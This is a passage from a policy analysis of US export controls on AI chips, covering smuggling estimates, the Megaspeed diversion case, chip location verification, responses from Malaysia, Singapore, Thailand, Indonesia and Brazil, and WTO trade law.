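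BIS could publish one set of security and reporting conditions for ordinary orders in all five countries and negotiate only the exceptions. For the smallest orders, it could bring back the ten-day notice of the 1990s. The Brazilian university would then know when its eight chips could leave Taiwan, and officials could still object. But they would have to read the notices on time, because the chips could ship if officials missed the deadline.

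## Does choosing countries one by one stop diversion to China?

Supporters of a country list argue that it improves security because diversion happens mostly in a few places. If BIS requires licences only there, its officers can study the buyers most likely to pass chips on to China, while exporters to Germany or India carry on as before. Critics reply that a buyer who can't get chips in Malaysia will order them in a country that BIS hasn't named, so BIS will always be adding countries after smugglers have started using them.

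Both claims have some support. The best-documented case involves three countries on the November 2026 list, which suggests that BIS is looking in roughly the right region. But BIS was slow to act there, and it has little information about sales to the countries where buyers would go next.

### How many chips reach China?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The paper uses press investigations to simulate two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a cloud company acts as a front, buys in bulk and passes on part of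 the order. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year.

The newest estimate is much higher. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total.

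Epoch AI reached that figure in two ways. The first starts with public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. The calculation can be roughly reproduced. Suppose that half of those chips really reached China, or 141,000. The total then depends on what share of all smuggling has come to light:

141,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 176,000

141,000 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

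141,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,410,000

Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. Its own estimate on this side is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about how much smuggling goes undetected. The 25% is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells. It gives a median of 700,000.

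| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The table uses Epoch AI's conversions into H100s, so the first median is below 140,000. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. If the CNAS method is wrong, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

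Two cases account for almost 90% of the allegedly diverted chips in Epoch AI's database. One involves Megaspeed. In the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, and many of the allegations in the database have not been proven in court. Still, if a few large buyers are responsible for most of the diversion, BIS can reduce it substantially without catching every small reseller.

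### Did trade shift after earlier restrictions?

The clearest example of displacement is Russia. Grunewald and Fist cite customs data showing that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. Most of those were presumably ordinary chips, which are easier to move and replace than AI servers. But the paper also cites a Bloomberg report that in six months nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through a pharmaceutical company in India, which is not on the November list.

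The figures for Southeast Asia are harder to interpret. In March 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) reported that the US government had asked Malaysia to watch Nvidia shipments closely and make sure servers reached the right data centres. The next month, Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, the category that includes most AI chips, reached a record $2.74 billion. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), imports for January to April came to $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

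The warning didn't reduce imports, but that doesn't prove that diversion rose. Malaysia was building many data centres, and buyers may have rushed to take delivery before the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline. Tom's Hardware noted that the customs codes for computer systems cover both AI servers and cheap laptops, although Taiwan's shipments of those systems to Malaysia started to climb right after the United States restricted chip sales to China. The figures also end before Malaysia introduced its own export permit in July 2025, so they can't show whether the permit made a difference.

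AleksandarK reports in *US Investigates Possible "Singapore" Loophole in China's Access to NVIDIA GPUs* that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 9% to 22% over two years as US controls on China tightened. This is even weaker evidence, because a company can pay for chips in Singapore and have them delivered elsewhere.

A criminal case in Singapore shows that a single country's records may reveal little about where servers end up. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about who would use their servers. Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million. The servers went to Malaysia, but the Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said investigators did not know whether that was the final destination (Fortune, 2025).

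BIS did not name the five countries until November 2026, so this evidence does not show buyers leaving a country because BIS had named it. It does show how long listing a country can take. About 20 months passed between Washington's request to Malaysia and the licence requirement, while Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips could reach Chinese buyers within weeks. The Secretary of Commerce can now add countries faster, but officials still have to notice the problem first.

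Moving to another country also takes smugglers some effort. They can open a shell company almost anywhere, but a front that orders tens of thousands of chips needs a believable data centre, with a building and a large power supply, and few countries have many such sites. This should slow down large buyers, provided someone checks that the data centre exists. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the intermediary had nowhere to store or use most of the servers it bought.

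### What is Megaspeed accused of?

Megaspeed is a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, it grew out of a Chinese gaming business and committed to buying billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware within a short time. US officials became suspicious when its imports seemed too large for its known data centres.

Megaspeed has been accused of sending chips to China, which would be illegal without a licence, and of renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* drew on shipment records, site visits in four countries and more than 30 interviews. It found that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which the newspaper noted was not necessarily illegal. Nvidia replied that there was no evidence of diversion.

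The best figures on missing chips come from Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. From its founding until November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for. At the same average price, the missing chips would be worth about $1.7 billion.

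Those 50,000 chips may not be in China. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a site or sold lawfully to another operator when Nvidia counted. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Ang reports that Megaspeed allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. That sum exceeds the value of all the imports in the Bloomberg count, so it must cover a longer period or a wider set of transactions, and it should not be read as the value of the missing chips.

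Three governments in the region are looking into the company:

- **Singapore:** OECD's *US and Singapore Investigate Megaspeed for Alleged Illegal Supply* (2025) recorded the American and Singaporean investigations in October 2025. Police confirmed in November 2026 that theirs was continuing. It concerns suspected false declarations linked to server purchases, according to Ng (2026), in *What is Megaspeed*, a report by the broadcaster CNA.
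- **Malaysia:** The trade ministry is checking with customs whether a local subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, re-exported any chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that it had never cleared either company.
- **Indonesia:** Police searched the local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no AI chips.

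The account of the Indonesian search comes from one unnamed senior official quoted in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The official also alleged that most of the company's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China. Indonesian police declined to comment on the quantity.

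Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. According to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. A complete count with serial numbers could settle much of the argument about the 50,000 chips, though Megaspeed is paying the firm doing the count.

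### Would a country list have caught it?

Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are all on the November list, and Megaspeed is not headquartered in the United States. If the list had existed in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a licence for every shipment, and BIS could have refused to license further orders until the earlier chips were running in a data centre. That would have given BIS a real chance to stop the alleged diversion.

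But the warning signs were about the company. Megaspeed's Chinese origins and outsized orders would have been just as suspicious in Vietnam or Poland, where, under the list, BIS would have had no application to examine. Most large customers in Malaysia were also unlike Megaspeed. Even if all the missing chips had passed through Malaysia, they would equal only about 15% of the value of the graphics processors the country imported from January 2024 to April 2025, and Megaspeed had several more months to import them. Many licences in the five countries will therefore go to legitimate buyers.

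The list would also have done little to stop Chinese customers from remotely using any chips that stayed in Johor. The November rule leaves that problem to its separate control on data centres.

### A licence requirement for every country

A worldwide requirement would leave smugglers no unlisted country to move to. BIS could also compare a company's orders in different countries and notice, for example, that the same owner was applying for similar data centres in three of them.

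Requiring licenses for low-risk countries too would add to licensing officers' workload. An officer reviewing routine orders from Norway has less time to check a new company in Penang, so the wider coverage could weaken the review of risky buyers. Allies would also object, as they did to the AI Diffusion Rule.

Grunewald and Fist propose a lighter requirement, that sellers notify BIS of every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could introduce this under its existing powers. A notice does not stop a shipment, and a dishonest seller can lie in it, but it would create a record of where each chip was supposed to be, which investigators could compare with what they found. Notices would also take honest exporters much less time than licences.

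### Vetting buyers wherever they are

The second alternative is to judge companies instead of countries, as the validated end-user programme does. This fits the evidence better because two buyers account for most of the alleged diversion. A company could buy freely in Malaysia if it passed a thorough check, but couldn't buy chips in any country if it failed.

Its weakness is that front companies are set up to look legitimate. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed, a large customer, but the inspections uncovered the gap only after the chips had been delivered. In another case in Epoch AI's database, a broker ordered 2,400 chips, enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but the chips allegedly still went to the wrong buyer. A company can also change owners after it passes, and new companies can replace one that fails.

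Exporters have limited reasons to look harder for diversion. Grunewald and Fist point out that criminal penalties require a wilful violation, so a seller that asks few questions is safer than one that finds signs of diversion and ships anyway. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof that the seller knew, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so. The charges against Supermicro employees show that an American headquarters does not guarantee good conduct, which is a reason for caution about the November rule's exemption for American-owned buyers.

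### Chips that report their location

The third approach is to check the chip itself. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of that server. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer as long as the secret key that identifies the chip is safe. A slow network can cause a false alarm, so a late reply should lead to an inspection rather than an automatic penalty.

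The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip measures in the defence bill of December 2026, is supposed to introduce such checks. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

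According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections of data centres or statements from companies could satisfy that wording in the draft act, in place of location signals. A signed statement would add little, because a front company would sign it. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, makes a good point about the inspections in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill calls them "periodic", and an operator that knows the date can prepare. Rehman wants them to be random or at very short notice.

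Accounts differ on whether the chip industry considers location checks feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that of course the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Foster's account is plausible because the physics is simple, though running the system for millions of chips is a bigger task than demonstrating it on one.

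Even a location verification system that worked perfectly would probably not cover the chips already in China. A smuggled chip that stays off the network sends no reply, so officials would learn that it was missing but not where it was. The system also would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Johor, because the chip would correctly report its location.

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill's chip controls within days. BIS would not have to wait for the act. It could make regular proof of location a condition of ordinary licences, as Grunewald and Fist suggest. The five listed countries would be a sensible place to start, since suppliers there already have to apply for licences.

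### What data would show whether the November rule works?

The rule is only a few weeks old, and the usual statistics will be hard to interpret. More refusals could mean that BIS is catching smugglers or that it is turning away honest buyers, and more prosecutions could mean better enforcement or more crime. New estimates of smuggling will also be too imprecise to settle whether the rule reduces diversion. Even if smuggling fell to half of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, it would still be well within the estimated range for that year.

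Random inspections would be more useful for estimating how many chips are missing. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random from those licensed to the five countries and found every one in place, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the total were missing. Checks on suspicious buyers are better for catching smugglers, but they can't produce this kind of estimate. BIS would need to do some of both and publish the results by country.

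Officials could detect displacement by comparing a country's chip imports with the power capacity its data centres add. Soeriaatmadja describes a planned 360-megawatt campus in Batam, Indonesia, that is due to receive up to 170,000 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need roughly 100 megawatts. If an unlisted country imported that many in a year and its data centres added only 30 megawatts, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else. The test is rough, since older chips use less power and some chips are stored before they are installed, but a gap that large would justify inspections.

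Chip prices in China would reflect every route. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States, while Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's. If the November rule makes smuggling harder, the mark-up and delivery times should rise. Other policies affect them too. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggling in about three months of 2025, after Washington restricted the H20. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales to China could raise prices even if the country list had no effect.

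BIS will have good records for the five countries, because suppliers have to apply or report. It will know much less about the unlisted countries where displaced buyers would go, because ordinary sales there need no licence and many chips arrive directly from Taiwan, so they don't appear in American customs data. Without a notification requirement like the one Grunewald and Fist propose, the first sign of a new diversion route may again be a jump in Taiwan's export figures.

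## How do buyer governments respond to being treated differently?

The five governments on the November 2026 list have mostly promised to cooperate while asking Washington for easier terms. Their first replies were milder than the European Commission's response to the 2025 tiers, probably because their data-centre industries depend on American chips. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

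### What the five governments said and did

Singapore responded within a day. In a joint statement, two ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with US authorities, including ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access", according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The ministries did not explain "trusted access", but it could mean an exemption for named companies like the one the UAE received in July.

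The ministries also said they do not condone companies that use their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. But they promised action only against those who break Singapore's laws. A company that violates a US licence condition may not have committed an offence in Singapore, which helps explain why prosecutors in the 2025 server case charged the three men with fraud.

In Malaysia, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres on 18 November to comply with the rule, which took effect the next day. He was still asking the US embassy and trade officials what it required, especially for data centres that serve third parties. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reported that he planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. *Malaysia to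 review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported a day later that customs and enforcement agencies would help with the review.

By 1 December Johari was openly frustrated. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule because "we don't even know who are importing these chips", and he asked the United States for a list of importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The government has also asked data centres not to do business with blacklisted Megaspeed entities.

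The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing or producing chips in Malaysia. The November rule does not forbid either. A Chinese company can still build a factory or data centre in Johor, but its suppliers need a licence to send it advanced American chips. Anwar can therefore keep his position while Malaysian companies comply with the rule.

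Thailand reacted the most calmly. Ang reported that its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was "prepared" and did not want the country to become a transshipment hub. She promised closer scrutiny of data centres. The central bank conditionally forecast limited damage, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

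A Thai technology industry source quoted in The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) was less calm, and expected higher costs and possible delays, particularly for projects that depend on Chinese customers. The newspaper also reported in a headline that the government had cited a "0.7% chip import share". If that figure counts only chips shipped from the United States, it understates Thailand's exposure, because most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan.

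Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effect on operations and investment. Brazil's government also began by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

### How does Malaysia's own permit work?

Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025 under an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The act requires permits for goods on an official list, which did not then include high-performance American AI chips, so the trade ministry relied on section 12, which covers unlisted goods. Under that section, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it, transshipping it or bringing it through Malaysia.

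The ministry announced that every such movement of these chips would immediately need a permit while it considered adding them to the list. This does not fit well with section 12, which depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. An exporter with no suspicions would still be wise to notify, since the announcement made no exception for ordinary sales.

For exporters that also need a US licence, such as a company in Penang that builds servers for a Thai buyer, the Malaysian permit is a second approval. US reviews averaged 62 days in 2025, and the Malaysian notice period is 30 days. Together they would take 62 days if they ran at the same time, or 92 if the Malaysian ministry wanted to see the US licence first. The ministry's decision could take longer than 30 days, because that is the minimum notice and not a deadline.

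Sometimes the Malaysian permit is the only approval required. A Taiwanese supplier can generally send H100s to an ordinary Indian buyer without a US licence, but if the ship stops at Port Klang, the cargo may need a Malaysian permit. The supplier could avoid the permit requirement by using another port.

The permit covers chips leaving Malaysia, so it gives officials no register of chips coming in. It also does not cover sales between Malaysian companies or rentals to customers in China. The lack of an import register helps explain Johari's complaint, because officials who do not know how many chips a company imported cannot easily tell whether some have left without a permit.

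### Being named as a risk

A country on the list may lose business even if BIS approves every licence. Banks and customers have to allow for the chips arriving late or not at all, and they may see the listing as a judgement on the country. Singapore's government evidently recognised this risk, since it mentioned the country's reputation twice in a short statement.

The US argues that diversion is more likely in these places and that a licence requirement is not an embargo. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, accepts the second point but notes that BIS identified no Brazilian company involved in diversion. He calls the listing preventive rather than proof of wrongdoing.

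Brazil has the best case for feeling unfairly labelled. In June 2026 Nvidia's regional chief denied that Latin America had been a route for restricted chips to China and said the company screens out suspicious bulk orders from unfamiliar countries (Patrick, *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling*). Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, and its checks failed to prevent the problems at Megaspeed. But BIS has published nothing about Brazil that would let outsiders judge whether Nvidia is right.

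### Terms as good as a neighbour's

A Malaysian company can compare its position with that of an exempt American competitor nearby in Johor, a company in the Philippines (which is not on the list), or G42 in Abu Dhabi.

In Brazil, Queiroz objects to the American exemption. The government created Redata to attract data-centre investment, but Brazilian companies that use it may now face more obstacles than American-owned ones. According to The Nation, some corporate customers in Thailand may move to American cloud companies because they expect those companies to have more certain access to the latest chips.

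The US government defends the differences by citing risk and cooperation. Other governments could copy some of what BIS praised in the UAE, such as its export controls and its work with a US export control officer.

The UAE's other advantages are harder to copy. Indonesia cannot base its chip policy on helping the United States in a future war, and few countries can promise investments on the Emirati scale. Malaysia and Singapore cooperated and were still put on the list. If one of the five got special terms, the other four would ask for them too.

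### American inspections on foreign soil

Site visits raise the question of sovereignty more directly. Fudan University, analysing the withdrawn draft of early 2026, argued that American checks on servers and operating logs would turn foreign data centres into something like US "enclaves". It added that operators might not get chips if they refused to identify their customers, and might lose those customers if they agreed.

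US officials need a way to check the promises in a licence application. A sales contract would not have shown the empty server racks that Indonesian police found at Megaspeed's subsidiary. But American officers have no general right to enter a building in Jakarta, so they depend on the consent of the company and the host government.

BIS can respond to a host government's refusal to allow a check by restricting the company it wanted to inspect. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, if the government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List, which removes access to licence exceptions and adds paperwork. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose its supplies because of a dispute between two governments, even if it was willing to be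 inspected.

Fudan University's objection is stronger for logs than for hardware, because operating logs may contain confidential information about customers' work, while counting servers reveals little about customers. Local inspectors could do much of the counting, as the Indonesian police did at the FBI's request. American suppliers have serial numbers and delivery records, and Malaysian officials have the authority to enter buildings in Malaysia. Johari's request for a list of importers would be a reasonable first step towards combining those records with that authority.

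### Chip access as leverage in trade disputes

The suspicion that chip controls are also about trade is strongest in Brazil, which was already in a serious dispute with Washington. In July 2026 the United States announced 25% tariffs on some Brazilian goods over alleged unfair trade practices. Brazil then opened a process that could lead to retaliation, according to Reuters' *Brazil opens reciprocity process against US over tariffs* (2026). The two governments also argued over visas, and the State Department revoked the Brazilian ambassador's visa. President Lula still said he did not want "any fight with the United States" (Fortune, 2026).

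Igor Lucena, an economist interviewed in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (Galão, 2026), attributes the chip listing to American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and its criticism of the Trump administration. He thinks the listing could be among the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil. That may prove true if BIS refuses most licence applications, but the rule itself only requires a licence.

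No public document shows that the tariff dispute put Brazil on the list, and the US government's stated reason is diversion. Lucena's explanation is plausible mainly because BIS gave no evidence specific to Brazil. The Trump administration has also linked export controls with trade and investment before. The UAE's investments helped it get better terms, and BIS has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

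Brazil has a large public project at stake as well as private ones. Queiroz describes a plan to spend about 1 billion reais on expanding the country's supercomputing capacity, which may require thousands of advanced chips. The plan is meant to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign computing, but the government may need American permission to receive the equipment even after it has chosen a supplier.

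The five countries may also be caught up in bargaining between the United States and China. The Commerce Department issued the rule on the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The scandal at Nvidia could also explain the timing. But if Washington later eased the rule as a concession to Beijing, governments in Southeast Asia would have more grounds to doubt that the risk of diversion was the only reason for it.

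### Pressure to exclude Chinese companies

Southeast Asia's greatest commercial danger is probably losing Chinese customers. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of the region's data-centre capacity at roughly 32% to 63%. A "link" could mean ownership, a rental contract or something looser, and some of the capacity may contain no advanced American chips.

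The November rule's threshold of 200 GB300s is small beside such figures. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the figure implied by the planned campus in Batam:

200 × 2.1 = 420 kilowatts

That is about 0.4% of a 100-megawatt site. To avoid the licence requirement, an operator would have to turn away nearly all large Chinese AI customers, or at least keep them in a separate data centre.

The Commerce Department says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. This argument is coherent, because a company can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. The exception for commercial recommender systems also allows some ordinary Chinese business. But Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, quoted by Galão, thinks the regulatory burden has shifted from hardware makers to cloud companies.

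Washington has put pressure on Chinese suppliers too. Fudan University says the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment as one of the conditions for its chips. Other countries may find that harder to accept. Larissa Wachholz, a fellow at the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, argued that Brazil should welcome investment from every country, according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026). Her view is close to Anwar's, although she spoke five months before the rule.

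### Does unequal licensing fit world trade rules?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, covers exports as well as imports. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, a member that gives an advantage to a product destined for one country must give the same advantage to like products destined for all other members. Article XI bans export restrictions other than duties, taxes and similar charges, and expressly includes restrictions imposed through export licences.

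On its face, country-by-country approval conflicts with both articles. A GB300 going to a listed Emirati buyer needs no licence, while an identical chip going to a Malaysian company does.

Even if a licence is granted, the delay in issuing it may still be a problem under trade law. In *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a GATT panel ruling on a complaint from the European Economic Community found that Japan's delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were a restriction under Article XI. BIS's average wait in 2025 was 62 days, but many exporters reported waiting longer than three months.

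The United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have repeatedly disagreed.

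| Ruling | Measure | Did the security exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Russian limits on goods from Ukraine crossing Russia | Yes, because relations between the two countries had become an emergency |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) | Saudi treatment of a Qatari broadcaster after the two countries cut ties | Partly; it did not excuse the failure to prosecute piracy |
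| *US – Steel and Aluminium Products* (2022) | US tariffs on imported metals | No, because global overcapacity was not an emergency in international relations |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | US requirement to label Hong Kong goods as Chinese | No, because the situation was not grave enough |

The Saudi case concerned a parallel exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The reasoning in both this case and the Russian case requires at least a plausible connection between the measure and the security interest.

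A licence requirement for Malaysia could meet that test if the United States showed a real risk that chips would be diverted to China, even without an emergency in US relations with Malaysia. It would be harder to prove a sufficiently grave emergency with China while the two presidents were meeting and BIS was willing to license H200s for Chinese buyers. The military-supply clause might be a better defence because it does not require an emergency, but the United States would have to connect the restricted trade to the Chinese military.

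Other parts of US policy would be harder to defend. Import restrictions on Malaysian furniture would have little to do with chip smuggling, and a demand for investment in American data centres would have even less.

A win at the WTO would probably not help much. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019. The United States appealed against both 2022 rulings anyway, which left them without legal force. A government that brought a complaint would also be challenging the country whose licences its companies need.

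A complaint can still be useful in negotiations. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chip-making materials sold to South Korea, then removed the country from its list of favoured destinations. South Korea complained to the WTO but withdrew the case in 2023 as relations improved, and Japan put it back on the list without a ruling. The five governments will probably also prefer talks to a ruling.

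### Can buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Chinese chips are a realistic choice for some buyers, but not for the whole region. The Thai industry source in The Nation expects Chinese cloud companies in Thailand to consider them. These companies already work with Chinese suppliers and may have engineers who know the software. Lucena is much more doubtful about Brazil. He thinks it could hardly import the most advanced chips from anyone else.

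Supply is the first difficulty. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. That was a plan, not a count of chips delivered. A 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000, so the planned output can be converted as follows:

600,000 × 12,000 = 7.2 billion TPP ≈ 120,000 GB300s

Replacing the 5,000 GB300s in the hypothetical Johor data centre would take about 25,000 Huawei 910Cs, or 4% of the year's planned production. If Qatar's 300,000 chips were all GB300s, Huawei would need two and a half years of production at that rate to match them. TPP exaggerates the difference for some work because it counts the GB300's very high speed at 4 bits. For training at 16 bits, one GB300 is worth about three 910Cs instead of five.

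Huawei has newer chips and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so total Chinese output is higher. But Chinese customers want those chips as well. Some have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia hardware, which suggests domestic chips did not meet their needs. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad, which could also increase demand for Huawei's chips at home and leave fewer for export.

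Buying Huawei's Ascend chips also carries a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. A Thai company that bought Ascend chips to avoid waiting for a US licence could therefore still face penalties from BIS.

That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The episode suggests that even a small order can become a diplomatic problem, although it may also have reminded Washington that Malaysia had another possible supplier.

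Many ordinary customers will find it easier to rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company than to move their software to Huawei chips. Renting would give them the computing power they need, but their governments would be no less dependent on the United States.

### What has China said and done?

In December 2022, China requested WTO consultations, the first stage of a dispute, over the chip restrictions the United States had introduced that October. It has also encouraged its own companies to use domestic chips and has at times discouraged them from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

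Beijing has put pressure on third countries too. After BIS warned about Ascend chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped carry them out, could be violating Chinese law. That November the ministry expressed "grave concerns" to Malaysia about parts of Malaysia's new trade agreement with the United States.

Companies in the region could face conflicting demands from the United States and China. If a Malaysian data centre cancels a Chinese customer's contract to satisfy BIS, the customer might complain to Chinese authorities that the operator is enforcing a foreign sanction. If the data centre keeps the contract, its supplier may need an American licence for the next shipment. An operator with a parent company or other assets in China would have the most to lose.
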